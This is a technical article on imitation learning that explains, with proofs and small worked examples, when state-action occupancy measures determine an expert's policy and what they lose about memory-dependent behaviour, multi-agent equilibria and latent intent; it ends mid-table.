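# Whether state-action occupancy measures identify an imitation policy, and what latent intent adds

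## Imitation by matching how often an expert visits states and takes actions

In imitation learning, a program learns to act from records of an expert's behaviour. The expert may be a human driver, or a slow algorithm that engineers want to replace with a fast one. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define the goal as approximating the expert's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, from a dataset of its behaviour. They add that this definition becomes vague in practice, because some tasks require the expert's exact path while others allow a different path to a similar result.

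One large family of imitation methods trains a policy until it visits each state, and takes each action there, about as often as the expert does. These frequencies make up the state-action occupancy measure, ρ(s,a), which is the discounted share of time a policy spends in state s taking action a. Matching ρ is enough for some purposes, but for others it recovers little about the expert.

### States, actions and policies

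The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution p₀(s) over starting states, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), a reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor gives step t a weight of γ^t, so later steps count for less. In imitation learning, the learner never sees the reward.

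Suppose a truck starts at a depot, where its driver can either wait for another step or leave for the road. On the road, the only action is to return, which brings the truck back to the depot one step later. Let γ = 1/2, which is far lower than practitioners use but simplifies the arithmetic.

*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) uses the most general definition of a policy, which is any function from the history so far to a probability distribution over actions. A Markovian policy, π(a|s), is the special case whose action probabilities depend only on the current state and do not change over time. A history-dependent policy may also use earlier states and actions, or the time step. For example, a driver who tosses a fair coin at every step in the depot to decide whether to wait or leave follows a Markovian policy. A driver who waits exactly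 once on each visit follows a history-dependent policy, because the decision to leave depends on having already waited.

A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions, s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on. Under a Markovian policy the first T steps have probability

P(s_0, a_0, …, s_T) = p₀(s_0) · Π_{t=0}^{T−1} π(a_t|s_t) P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).

For a history-dependent policy, the factor π(a_t|s_t) becomes the probability of a_t given the history up to step t. These probabilities make up the trajectory distribution, which contains everything an observer could learn by watching the states and actions of repeated runs. The coin-tossing driver sometimes waits five steps in a row and the driver who waits exactly once never does, so their trajectory distributions differ.

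### The occupancy measure and its flow constraints

The occupancy measure boils the trajectory distribution down to one number per state-action pair:

ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_{t=0}^∞ γ^t P(s_t=s, a_t=a).

The weights γ^t add up to 1/(1−γ), so the factor 1−γ in front makes ρ a probability distribution. If a run is stopped at random, with probability 1−γ at each step, ρ(s,a) is the probability that it stops at state s with action a. Laroche and colleagues leave out the factor 1−γ, so their version gives expected discounted counts instead of probabilities. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how travellers choose routes, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) caution against mixing up such units. Multiplying undiscounted visit counts per trip by the number of travellers gives the expected traffic on a link, but multiplying the normalised ρ by that number does not.

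Not every table of numbers can be an occupancy measure. Weight on a state has to come from somewhere: either the process starts there, or it arrives from another state-action pair. As an equation, for every state s,

Σ_a ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') ρ(s',a').

These are the flow constraints. The probability of being in s at step t+1 is the sum, over all pairs (s',a'), of the probability of that pair at step t times P(s|s',a'). Multiplying by (1−γ)γ^{t+1}, summing over t, and adding the term for the starting step gives the constraint for s. The derivation uses the Markov property of the environment but assumes nothing about the policy, so history-dependent policies obey the same constraints.

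The truck's road state receives weight only from departures, so if the driver tosses a coin to decide whether to leave, ρ(road) = ½ · ρ(depot, leave) = ¼ · ρ(depot). The two shares add to 1, so the depot gets 0.8 and the road gets 0.2. The coin splits the depot's 0.8 into 0.4 for waiting and 0.4 for leaving. Even a driver who always leaves puts only 1/3 of the weight on the road, so no driver can match a target table that puts half its weight there.

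Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, describe the set of admissible tables as a polytope, a flat-sided convex body. This shape can make optimization easier. One common matching objective is generally non-convex when the policy is the variable, as *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) points out, but it becomes a convex problem with one linear constraint per state when the occupancy measure is the variable.

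### Why the return depends only on ρ

The return of a policy is its expected discounted total reward. Because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, the time steps can be collected first and the rewards applied afterwards:

J(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t)] = (1/(1−γ)) Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) r(s,a).

The return is therefore linear in ρ and depends on the driver only through ρ. If each step on the road earns 1, the coin-tossing driver's return is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If leaving also costs 0.25 in fuel, the return is 2 × (0.2 − 0.25 × 0.4) = 0.2.

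Laroche and colleagues prove the formula for every policy whose return exists, with or without memory. So occupancy-equivalent policies, those with the same ρ in the same environment, have the same return under every reward of the form r(s,a). If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the returns of two policies differ by at most 1/(1−γ) times the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancy tables. At γ = 0.99, a total difference of 0.01 changes the return by at most 1, while a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 100.

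The formula assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. It doesn't cover a bonus for never waiting twice in a row unless the state is redefined to include the previous action.

### Imitation as matching

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) set the standard modern form of training a policy by matching ρ. Behavioural cloning, one of the two main ways to learn a policy from demonstrations at the time, treats the recorded state-action pairs as supervised examples and fits π(a|s) directly. Small errors can then carry the learner into states the expert seldom visited, where it makes more errors. Occupancy matching penalises this drift because it also accounts for which states the learner reaches under its own actions.

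The other route was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost function (a negative reward) that would explain the expert's behaviour and then runs reinforcement learning on it. Ho and Ermon thought this a long way round. It usually meant solving a reinforcement learning problem over and over in an inner loop, in order to obtain a cost function that still did not say how to act. They proved that the two steps together are equivalent to a single problem,

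minimise over π: D(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π),

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of learner and expert, D measures how far apart they are, and H(π) is the causal entropy, a bonus for randomness in the choice of actions. The form of D depends on the penalty that the inverse step places on cost functions. With no penalty at all the learner must match ρ_E exactly, which sounds ideal and is useless in practice: a finite set of demonstrations in a large environment misses most state-action pairs, and an exact match would forbid the learner ever to visit them.

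Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty that turns D into the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a smooth measure of the gap between two distributions. It has the advantage that a classifier can estimate it from samples. The classifier, or discriminator, takes a state-action pair and outputs the probability D(s,a) that the pair came from the learner. The best possible output is ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_E). Suppose the expert truck driver tosses a fair coin and the learner currently leaves three times out of four:

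| State and action | Expert ρ_E | Learner ρ_π | Best classifier output |
|---|---|---|---|
| depot, wait | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| depot, leave | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| road, return | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.58 |

The learner then takes a small reinforcement learning step to lower the total of log D(s,a) over the pairs it visits. Waiting has a low log D(s,a), so the learner waits more. It then retrains the classifier with fresh trajectories from the new policy and repeats the loop. When the two tables agree, the classifier outputs 1/2 for every pair, so log D(s,a) no longer favors any pair over another.

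The reward must keep changing because, as Zahavy and colleagues show, some deterministic policy is optimal for any fixed reward. Without an entropy bonus, no fixed reward can make a randomized policy the only optimal one.

Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder physics tasks, except for a simulated arm called Reacher, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, on a scale where a random policy gets 0. On the 3D humanoid it equalled the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. On Reacher, behavioural cloning needed less data. The experiments measured performance as return under the task's true cost function, so they give good evidence that the method reproduces an expert's score, but they did not test whether the humanoid walked the way the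 expert did.

Researchers still use ρ matching for imitation. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) uses the same Jensen-Shannon objective as background for imitation among several agents, and *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) treats it as one of the f-divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness of f-divergences. Early in training, the learner often visits states the expert never did, and the classifier then saturates and provides almost no gradient. Optimal transport avoids this problem by measuring how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The choice of measure greatly affects training, but it matters much less for what a perfect match would mean, because all measures that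 are zero only when ρ_π = ρ_E have the same target.

The choice of states and actions changes the target. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) formulates the problem for language models, with the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. It also considers treating a full response as one action, in which case the matched distribution is over complete responses.

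### Three things one might want back

Someone who trains an imitator may want it to earn the same return as the expert, behave the same way, or act with the same intent. The return is a single number for each reward function. Behaviour, in the strict sense, is the distribution over trajectories, including which actions tend to follow which. Intent, written x, is a hidden variable inside the expert that influences its actions but not how the environment responds to them. For example, a truck driver might want to finish early on some days and take every job on others, but the truck handles the same either way.

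Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. Tran and colleagues give an example of how a matched path can still have several explanations. A traveller who avoids a toll road may be sensitive to the price, facing a school deadline, without a suitable vehicle, or badly informed. Some of these explanations concern the traveller's mind and others the traveller's circumstances.

Which of the three can be recovered from ρ is a question of identifiability. In the basic definition, models are identifiable when no two of them produce the same observed distribution. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) extends this to any feature of a model. Let λ(m) be what can be observed under model m and θ(m) the feature of interest. Then θ is identifiable if, for all models m and m' in the class under consideration, λ(m) = λ(m') implies θ(m) = θ(m').

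Whether data identify a model depends on the class of models considered. For example, the square of a number identifies the number among the non-negative reals but not among all reals. Identification also depends on which models count as equivalent, since models often differ in ways that no one cares about. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives the classic case from inverse reinforcement learning. Adding Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state and s' is the next state, does not change the behaviour of an expert who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. Conversely, any two rewards that lead to the same policy differ by a term of this form, so behaviour identifies the reward only up to that equivalence. Hidden intents can be identified at best up to renaming, because no data on behaviour can determine whether "finish early" should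 be intent 1 or intent 2.

If we observe only the expert's state-action occupancy measure ρ(s,a) in a known environment, we can identify the expert's return for any class of policies, because the return is a function of ρ. We can also identify the trajectory distribution if the expert is Markovian, because ρ then determines the policy at every visited state. Laroche and colleagues show that we cannot do this if the expert may have memory. Intent does not appear in ρ(s,a), and recovering it requires more observations or more assumptions.

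More data of the same kind reduces estimation error but does not resolve non-identifiability. Basse and Bojinov quote the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 reserved the term for limits on inference "even from an infinite number of observations". Kang likewise notes that if two models give the data the same distribution, no method can tell them apart. Estimation error shrinks as the sample grows. One hundred independent depot decisions estimate a fair coin's probability to within about 0.05, and ten thousand to within about 0.005. *What can be estimated?* (2019) describes an intermediate case, in which a model is identifiable but the map from observations back to models is discontinuous, so tiny errors in the data can still produce large errors in the answer.

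Infinitely many demonstrations would give the truck's learner ρ_E exactly. But if the learner compares only ρ, it still could not tell a coin-tossing driver from a driver with memory who has the same ρ. The raw recordings may well be enough to tell them apart within a few trips, because they preserve the order of events.

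## When the occupancy measure determines the policy

If an expert's choices depend only on the current state, they can be reconstructed from ρ with one division per state-action pair. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) gave a short direct proof. The paper addressed a slightly different problem from imitation, in which an apprentice had to earn at least as much as an expert under an unknown reward, knowing only that the reward was a weighted average of certain candidate rewards. Earlier algorithms returned a random mixture of several policies, and Syed and colleagues wanted a single Markovian policy with the same return.

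Their theorem has two halves. In terms of the normalised ρ (their own version leaves out the factor 1−γ), they are:

- If a non-negative table ρ satisfies the flow constraints, it is the occupancy measure of the Markovian policy π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ_{a'} ρ(s,a').
- If ρ is the occupancy measure of some Markovian policy, then that policy is the one the formula gives.

Each admissible occupancy measure ρ belongs to exactly one Markovian policy π, but a policy with memory can have the same ρ.

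### The proof

Write w(s) = Σ_a ρ(s,a) for the weight of state s, and suppose for now that every state has positive weight. The flow constraints fix how much weight enters each state. The proof uses a stricter set of equations, which also fix how π splits that weight among the actions. For every s and a,

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) · [ (1−γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') ρ(s',a') ].

We call these the π-constraints. If a table ρ satisfies the flow constraints and we define π by the division, then ρ also satisfies the π-constraints, because the flow constraints make the bracket equal to w(s), and π(a|s) · w(s) = ρ(s,a) by definition.

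The true occupancy measure of π, ρ_π, also satisfies the π-constraints. Because π depends only on the current state, not on the route to it, the probability that π takes action a in state s at step t+1 is π(a|s) times the probability of arriving in s at that step. Summing over the steps, as for the flow constraints, gives these constraints.

It remains to show that the π-constraints have only one solution. Let d be the difference between two solutions. The starting term cancels, which leaves

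d(s,a) = γ π(a|s) Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') d(s',a').

We take absolute values and sum over all s and a. The transition probabilities out of each pair sum to 1, and so do the action probabilities in each state, so the total of |d| is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the total must be zero. Hence ρ = ρ_π, which proves the first half. Syed and colleagues reach the same conclusion by showing that the matrix of the system is strictly diagonally dominant by columns and therefore invertible.

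The second half starts from a Markovian policy π and its occupancy measure ρ, which we already know satisfies the π-constraints. Summing these constraints over a gives the flow constraints, so the bracketed term is again w(s) and ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) · w(s). Dividing by w(s) gives π(a|s).

In practice, one can optimise the table and then compute the policy from it. Syed and colleagues used this to build LPAL, an algorithm that solves a single linear program. It finds the table with the largest margin B over the expert that holds under every candidate reward. In a 48-by-48 grid world with 2,304 candidate rewards, LPAL took 11 seconds to find a policy with at least 95% of the expert's return. The faster of the two variants that did not use linear programming took 1,402 seconds.

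How much of the expert's behaviour LPAL recovers depends on the list of candidate rewards. Syed and colleagues also tested LPAL in a driving simulator with three candidate rewards, for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. LPAL matched each of three experts on the reward that expert did best on. But averaged over random weightings of the three rewards, it earned more than the expert it learned from (8.84 against 8.25 for the fast driver), so it can't have been driving the same way.

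At the other extreme, suppose every state-action pair has its own candidate reward, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 elsewhere. All occupancy tables have the same total, so no table can exceed the expert's in one cell without being lower in another. The best B is then 0, and only the expert's table achieves it. With these rewards, LPAL becomes exact occupancy matching, and by the theorem, the matched table determines the expert's policy.

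### Where the division fails

If w(s) = 0, every ρ(s,a) at that state is also 0, and the formula becomes 0/0. Syed and colleagues do not discuss this case. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restates the version in Martin Puterman's textbook, which divides only where the weight is positive and leaves the policy arbitrary on "unreachable" states. A state is unreachable in this sense if this particular policy never reaches it, even though another policy in the same environment might reach it easily.

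The proof still holds with this change. At a state with zero weight, the π-constraint becomes 0 = π(a|s) · 0, which is true for any π(a|s). Every choice of action probabilities at such states therefore gives the same ρ.

*Matching Multiple Experts*, by Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, states that two Markovian policies with the same ρ visit the same states and choose actions with the same probabilities in each of them. If the probabilities differed at a visited state, one policy would need a larger w(s) and a smaller probability for each action it takes there, because the products w(s)π(a|s) are equal. Its action probabilities would then add up to less than 1, which is impossible.

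In continuous environments, a single state usually has zero weight even when the policy often visits nearby states. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, therefore replace the division with an integral. For every set B of states and set D of actions, the joint weight on B and D must equal the integral of π(D|s) over B with respect to the state weights. This determines π except on a set of states with total weight zero. For example, if a car has zero probability of being exactly 3 metres from the kerb, nobody would ever see its driver do something odd only at that distance.

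### A two-state example

Suppose a robot starts at a charging dock, where it can "stay" or "go" to the shop floor. Once on the floor, it never returns to the dock, and at each step it works either slowly or fast. Let γ = 0.9.

Suppose the expert goes from the dock to the floor with probability 1/2, and works slowly on the floor with probability 3/4. The dock's weight is its starting weight of 0.1 plus 0.9 times half of its own weight, so w(dock) = 0.1/0.55 = 0.182, and the floor has the remaining 0.818.

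| State and action | ρ | Weight of the state | Recovered probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| dock, stay | 0.091 | 0.182 | 1/2 |
| dock, go | 0.091 | 0.182 | 1/2 |
| floor, slow | 0.614 | 0.818 | 3/4 |
| floor, fast | 0.205 | 0.818 | 1/4 |

Now take a second expert, who always stays at the dock. The dock has weight 1, and both floor entries are 0. Division recovers "always stay" at the dock but is undefined on the floor. Any learner that always stays at the dock is therefore occupancy-equivalent to this expert, whether it would work slowly, work fast or toss a coin on the floor.

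### What the gap can cost

If the occupancy measures match exactly and the start states and dynamics are unchanged, the gap has no effect. Every step has a positive discount weight, so a total weight of zero on the floor means that both the expert and the learner have zero probability of being there at any step. The learner's trajectory distribution is therefore identical to the expert's, as is its return.

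To see what happens otherwise, suppose the reward per step is 1 for slow work, −1 for fast work, and 0 at the dock. The expert never visited the floor but would have worked slowly there, whereas the learner happens to have a policy of working fast there.

- If both start on the floor, the expert earns 10 and the learner loses 10.
- If a worn dock makes "stay" slip onto the floor 5% of the time, 31% of the weight moves to the floor, and the returns are +3.1 and −3.1.
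- If the environment is unchanged but the learner goes by mistake at 1% of its steps, it spends 8% of its discounted time on the floor and loses 0.83, while the expert still earns 0.

The last case gets much worse over longer horizons. At γ = 0.99, the same 1% error rate puts half of the learner's weight on the floor. An error measure computed only at the expert's own states can understate the problem, because the two policies differ by one percentage point at the dock. *Matching Multiple Experts* gives the standard single-agent bound on the loss in return as ε/(1−γ)², where ε is the average difference in action probabilities at those states. This is looser by a factor of 1/(1−γ) than the bound for an equally large difference between the occupancy tables.

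In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested imitation from new start states. They trained a simulated car on four expert drives, all of which began close to the origin and headed for a goal about 14 metres away. They then started the car at random positions and angles in a 40-by-40-metre square. A planner that used the learned reward to replan at every step handled many more of these starts than a fixed policy trained with Ho and Ermon's adversarial method. The planner also had an approximate model of how the car moves, so its advantage was not due to the learned reward alone. The four drives also don't determine what the expert would have done from the far corner of the square. The planner relied on extrapolating the reward to such places, which often worked well on this task.

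### Other players can lead the learner off the expert's path

In a game, another player can steer the learner into an unvisited state even if the learner makes no error and the environment does not change.

A Markov game is a Markov decision process in which several players act at once, each with its own reward. Let V_i(π) be player i's return when the players jointly follow π. The Nash gap is the most that any one player could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs:

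NashGap(π) = max_i [ V_i(π_i*, π_{−i}) − V_i(π) ],

where π_{−i} stands for the policies of everyone except i, and π_i* is player i's best response to them. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies with a gap of zero.

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the problem with a route-planning app that learns from an older version of itself. If every driver obeys, matching the old app's occupancy measure makes every driver as well off as before. But a driver in a hurry may ignore the advice, and the driver's gain depends on what the app then recommends to everyone else, possibly in situations that never arose while people obeyed. The paper constructs a game in which the learner matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly, but the incentive to deviate exceeds that under the expert by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the game.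 Even infinitely many demonstrations would not help, because none of them includes the state reached when someone deviates.

They also show that this difficulty disappears with a single agent. An agent that is free to deviate can reach the same best return whether it starts from the learner's advice or the expert's. The difference between its two incentives to deviate is therefore the difference between the returns from following each set of advice, which occupancy matching has already removed.

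*Matching Multiple Experts* examines when matching ρ recovers an equilibrium. If the expert players are in equilibrium and visit every state, an exact match of ρ determines their joint policy everywhere, so the learned policy has a Nash gap of zero. If they miss some states, the gap can be of order 1/(1−γ), which is the worst possible up to a constant factor.

The proof adapts the game of Tang and colleagues. Two players share one reward, which is 1 in odd-numbered states and 0 in even-numbered ones. At the start state s₀, both the expert pair and the learner pair play the first action, then stay in even states and earn nothing. The two pairs' policies differ only at s₁, which neither pair visits. Player 1 can force a visit to s₁ by playing the second action at s₀. If player 2 follows the learner's policy, player 1 can repeat that action at s₁ to keep the game in odd states from then on.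 Player 1 then earns γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ) − 1, which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99.

The construction has a small flaw as printed. The reward at s₁ is 1, so player 1 could gain at least γ by making the same move against the expert pair, which means the expert pair is not quite in equilibrium. Setting the reward at s₁ to 0 removes that gain and still leaves the learner with a gap of γ²/(1−γ), or 8.1 at γ = 0.9, so the order of the result does not change. Because the two players share a reward, the deviation benefits both. The Nash gap here measures how far the learned policy is from an equilibrium, not how badly one player can hurt the other.

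Closing the gap requires either information about the unvisited states or a game in which those states don't matter. Tang and colleagues offer one algorithm for experts who visit every state with at least some minimum probability, and another that queries the expert for its actions in states reached by deviations. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr study games where each expert player's policy is a best response to anything the others might do. In these games, the Nash gap shrinks to zero with the error in the action probabilities at the states the expert visits, whatever the learned policy does elsewhere.

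The theorem holds for any positive weight, but dividing by a small weight magnifies errors. If a state has weight 0.001 and the expert splits it evenly between two actions, an error of 0.0005 in one cell can turn the recovered probability of 1/2 into 0. In a game from *Matching Multiple Experts*, a long chain of states delays a final state until the expert gives it almost no weight (73 states are enough to bring the weight below 0.005 when γ = 0.9). The learner's second player is wrong only in that final state, but player 1's best response changes in every state of the game. An exact match would have recovered the full equilibrium.

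### Matching states without actions

Video of an expert usually shows where the expert went but not which commands the expert gave. A learner can then match only the state weights w(s), which may not determine the policy even with full coverage. For example, on a ring of three states with a uniform start, always moving clockwise and always moving anticlockwise both give each state a weight of 1/3.

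The counterexample in *Matching Multiple Experts* also has three states and a uniform start, with two players who share a reward. Whenever their actions differ, they both lose 1. The expert players always choose the first action and earn 2/3 per step on average. In the learned policy, player 2 always chooses the second action. Both joint policies give each state a weight of 1/3. But at γ = 0.9 the expert policy's return is 6.7 and the learned policy's is −10, so player 2 could gain 16.7 by switching back to the first action.

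Matching transitions retains more information. The transition measure ρ(s,s') = Σ_a ρ(s,a) P(s'|s,a) is the discounted share of steps that go from s to s', and it easily separates clockwise from anticlockwise. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, worked out exactly what is still missing. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, which is zero only when two distributions are equal, and assume that learner and expert face the same dynamics. Then

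KL(ρ_π(s,a) ‖ ρ_E(s,a)) = KL(ρ_π(s,s') ‖ ρ_E(s,s')) + KL(ρ_π(a|s,s') ‖ ρ_E(a|s,s')).

Here ρ(a|s,s') is the probability that action a was taken, given an observed transition from s to s'. We get the identity by splitting the joint distribution of s, a and s' in two ways. If we take the state-action pair first and then the next state, the second part contributes nothing because the dynamics are shared. If we take the transition first and then the action, we get the two terms on the right.

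The last term vanishes when only one action could have produced each transition, and matching transitions is then as good as matching ρ(s,a). Yang and colleagues point out that many real systems don't meet this condition. A robotic hand with redundant joints, for example, can make the same change of pose with many combinations of forces. The shop-floor robot doesn't meet it either. At the dock, its next state shows whether it stayed or went, but on the floor, slow and fast work both lead back to the floor. The first expert spends 82% of its discounted time on the floor, yet its transitions there don't show whether it works slowly or fast.

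Han and colleagues note that deterministic, invertible transitions make the policy unique, and they list stochastic transitions among the problem cases. But if the dynamics are known, random transitions alone do not prevent us from recovering the policy. Suppose that steering left takes a robot left 90% of the time, and steering right takes it left 10% of the time. We cannot tell from a single move which way it steered, but if it ends up on the left 74% of the time, it must have steered left 80% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. This works whenever no action's distribution over next states is a weighted sum of the others'. It fails if we add a third action that takes the robot left or right with equal probability, because steering left half the time and right half the time produces the same distribution of moves.

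When transitions do not determine the actions, a learner needs another rule for choosing among them. Yang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the missing term that falls as the learner's behaviour becomes more random, so their algorithm adds a bonus for randomness to transition matching. It consistently outperformed other observation-only methods on their control tasks. But the bonus does not depend on what the expert did. On the shop floor, it would push the learner towards working slowly half the time, while the expert works slowly three quarters of the time. With the rewards used above, the expert earns 4.1 and this learner earns 0, even though all their transition frequencies match.

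## Policies with memory that share one occupancy measure

Dividing ρ(s,a) by the state's total occupancy, Σₐ ρ(s,a), recovers a Markovian expert's policy at every visited state. If the expert uses memory, the same division still gives a Markovian policy, and that policy has the same ρ as the expert. Laroche and colleagues prove this for every policy, however it depends on history, when γ < 1. A learner that sees only ρ therefore cannot rule out a memoryless expert, even if the expert used memory in every choice.

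### The theorem

Let π be any policy. At every visited state, define

π̄(a|s) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_t=s, a_t=a) / Σ_t γ^t P(s_t=s),

with the probabilities taken under π. Elsewhere π̄ can do anything. The theorem says that π and π̄ are occupancy-equivalent.

With finitely many states and actions, the theorem of Syed and colleagues implies that π and π̄ have the same occupancy measure. The occupancy measure of π satisfies the flow constraints even if π has memory, so it is also the occupancy measure of the Markovian policy π̄, which we get by dividing it by the total occupancy of each state.

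If a run is randomly stopped, π̄(a|s) is the probability that the expert is taking action a, given that it is stopped in state s. This averages the expert's action probabilities over all histories that end in s, weighting early visits more than late ones. The average depends on the starting distribution, the dynamics and the discount factor, so a policy that is equivalent to the expert in one environment may not be in another.

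The result is older than the 2022 preprint. Laroche and Tachet des Combes acknowledge in the published version, *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (2023), that textbooks have reported it for countable spaces for decades, and they present the extension to continuous spaces as new. For discounted problems, that extension seems to have precedents. Feinberg and colleagues (2019) attribute it to a 1997 work by Piunovskiy, among others, and add that Borkar's 1988 proof for countable spaces carries over because it needs no continuity assumptions.

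By the theorem, someone maximising a reward can search only memoryless policies without missing any achievable return. But ρ may not be enough to determine what the expert did, because infinitely many policies may share the same ρ once the class includes policies with memory. Whether ρ identifies a unique policy therefore depends on the class of policies considered.

Some occupancy measures determine behaviour even among policies with memory. Suppose ρ puts all the weight of each visited state on a single action. A policy that ever took a different action there would give that action positive weight, so every policy with this ρ must produce the same trajectories. Policies with the same ρ can behave differently only if ρ splits the weight of some visited state between actions, because a policy can then use its memory to select which action to take on each visit.

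Pooled demonstrations often split the weight in this way. Suppose half the recordings of the truck from the first example come from a driver who always leaves the depot and half from one who always waits. Together, they look like recordings of one driver who tosses a coin at the start and remembers the result. With γ = 1/2, the depot has weight 2/3 under the first driver and 1 under the second, for an average of 5/6. Leaving has an average weight of 1/3. The equivalent Markovian driver therefore leaves with probability (1/3)/(5/6) = 0.4 rather than 1/2, because the driver who always waits contributes more of the time spent in the depot.

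### A policy that loops twice and then stops

Laroche and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an environment that has one state and two actions. "Loop" leads back to the same state and "stop" ends the episode. The policy loops n times and then stops, so it has to count the loops.

Let n = 2 and γ = 0.9. Looping has weight 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and stopping has weight 0.9² = 0.81, leaving out the factor 1−γ, which cancels in the division. The equivalent Markovian policy loops with probability p = 1.9/2.71 = 0.70 and stops with probability 0.30. Its expected discounted number of loops is p + γp² + γ²p³ + … = p/(1−γp), which is again 1.9.

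The original policy always takes exactly three actions per episode. The Markovian policy does so with probability 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.30, or about 15%. Its most common episode length is one action, since it stops immediately 30% of the time. It also sometimes loops ten times or more.

Even the average episode length differs, at 3.35 actions for the Markovian policy and 3 for the original, because the two policies have the same discounted action counts but different undiscounted ones. At γ = 1, the division gives a looping probability of 2/3 and an average length of exactly 3, but only 4 in 27 episodes have three actions.

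### When the total weight is infinite

Discounting makes the total weight of the occupancy measure finite. Without discounting, Laroche and colleagues need the measure to be σ-finite, meaning that countably many sets, each of finite weight, cover all the state-action pairs. If there are finitely many pairs, the expected number of visits to each must be finite.

In a variant of the looping example, an agent tosses a coin once, then either stops immediately or loops forever. Without discounting, its expected number of stops is 1/2 and its expected number of loops is infinite. No Markovian policy has these counts. If a Markovian policy loops with any probability below 1, it eventually stops, so its expected number of stops is 1. If it loops with probability 1, that number is 0. With γ = 0.9, the agent's expected discounted counts are 5 loops and 1/2 a stop, and a Markovian policy that loops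 with probability 10/11 matches both.

Feinberg and colleagues also warn that Markovian policies may fail to match the returns of all policies when γ = 1. The equivalence still holds in absorbing models, where every policy reaches a final state in finite expected time. This condition is always met for imitation with a discount factor below 1.

### The left-right example

In the looping example, a learner could distinguish the original policy from the Markovian one by keeping a separate table for each time step, ρ_t(s,a) = P(s_t=s, a_t=a), because only the original policy always stops at its third action. In the next example, even these tables are the same for both policies.

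The environment has one state and two actions, L and R. The policy chooses its first action by a fair coin flip. At each later step, it repeats the previous action with probability κ and switches with probability 1−κ. We can interpret κ as the strength of a habit or as the persistence of a hidden intent.

- At κ = 1, each run is all L or all R.
- At κ = 1/2, every action is a fresh coin toss, so the policy is Markovian.
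- At κ = 0, the actions alternate, and only the first is random.

The first action is L with probability 1/2. If the same is true at step t, then at step t+1

P(L) = κ · 1/2 + (1−κ) · 1/2 = 1/2.

So the two actions are equally likely at every step for any κ, and ρ = (1/2, 1/2) for every discount factor. The value of κ affects only how actions at different steps depend on each other, and the action probabilities at any single step don't contain that information.

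Giving the learner a memory would not help if its training objective still compared only ρ. With the entropy bonus that Ho and Ermon add, the objective would even favour a policy that ignores history, because the Markovian policy has the highest causal entropy of all the policies with a given ρ. Averaging action probabilities over histories can only make them more random. Here the coin-tosser has log 2 of entropy at every step, while the policies with κ = 0 and κ = 1 have it at only one step. A learner with memory that matched the expert's ρ and then maximised the bonus would therefore end up tossing coins, whichever of these three policies the expert had followed.

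### What occupancy-equivalence preserves and what it loses

Policies with the same occupancy measure have equal expected returns under every reward r(s,a), so they also satisfy the same constraints on the expected discounted total of any function of state and action. For example, if one policy keeps expected discounted fuel use below a limit, the others do too.

The distribution of the return can change a great deal. Let L earn 1 and R earn 0. Actions k steps apart have correlation (2κ−1)^k, and summing the covariances gives

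Var(return) = (1 / (4(1−γ²))) · (1 + γ(2κ−1)) / (1 − γ(2κ−1)).

At γ = 0.9, the three policies compare as follows:

| | κ = 0 | κ = 1/2 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of L at any given step | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Expected return | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of return | 0.26 | 1.15 | 5 |
| Chance that the first two actions are both L | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that L ever occurs | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
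| Best accuracy in predicting an action from the one before | 100% | 50% | 100% |

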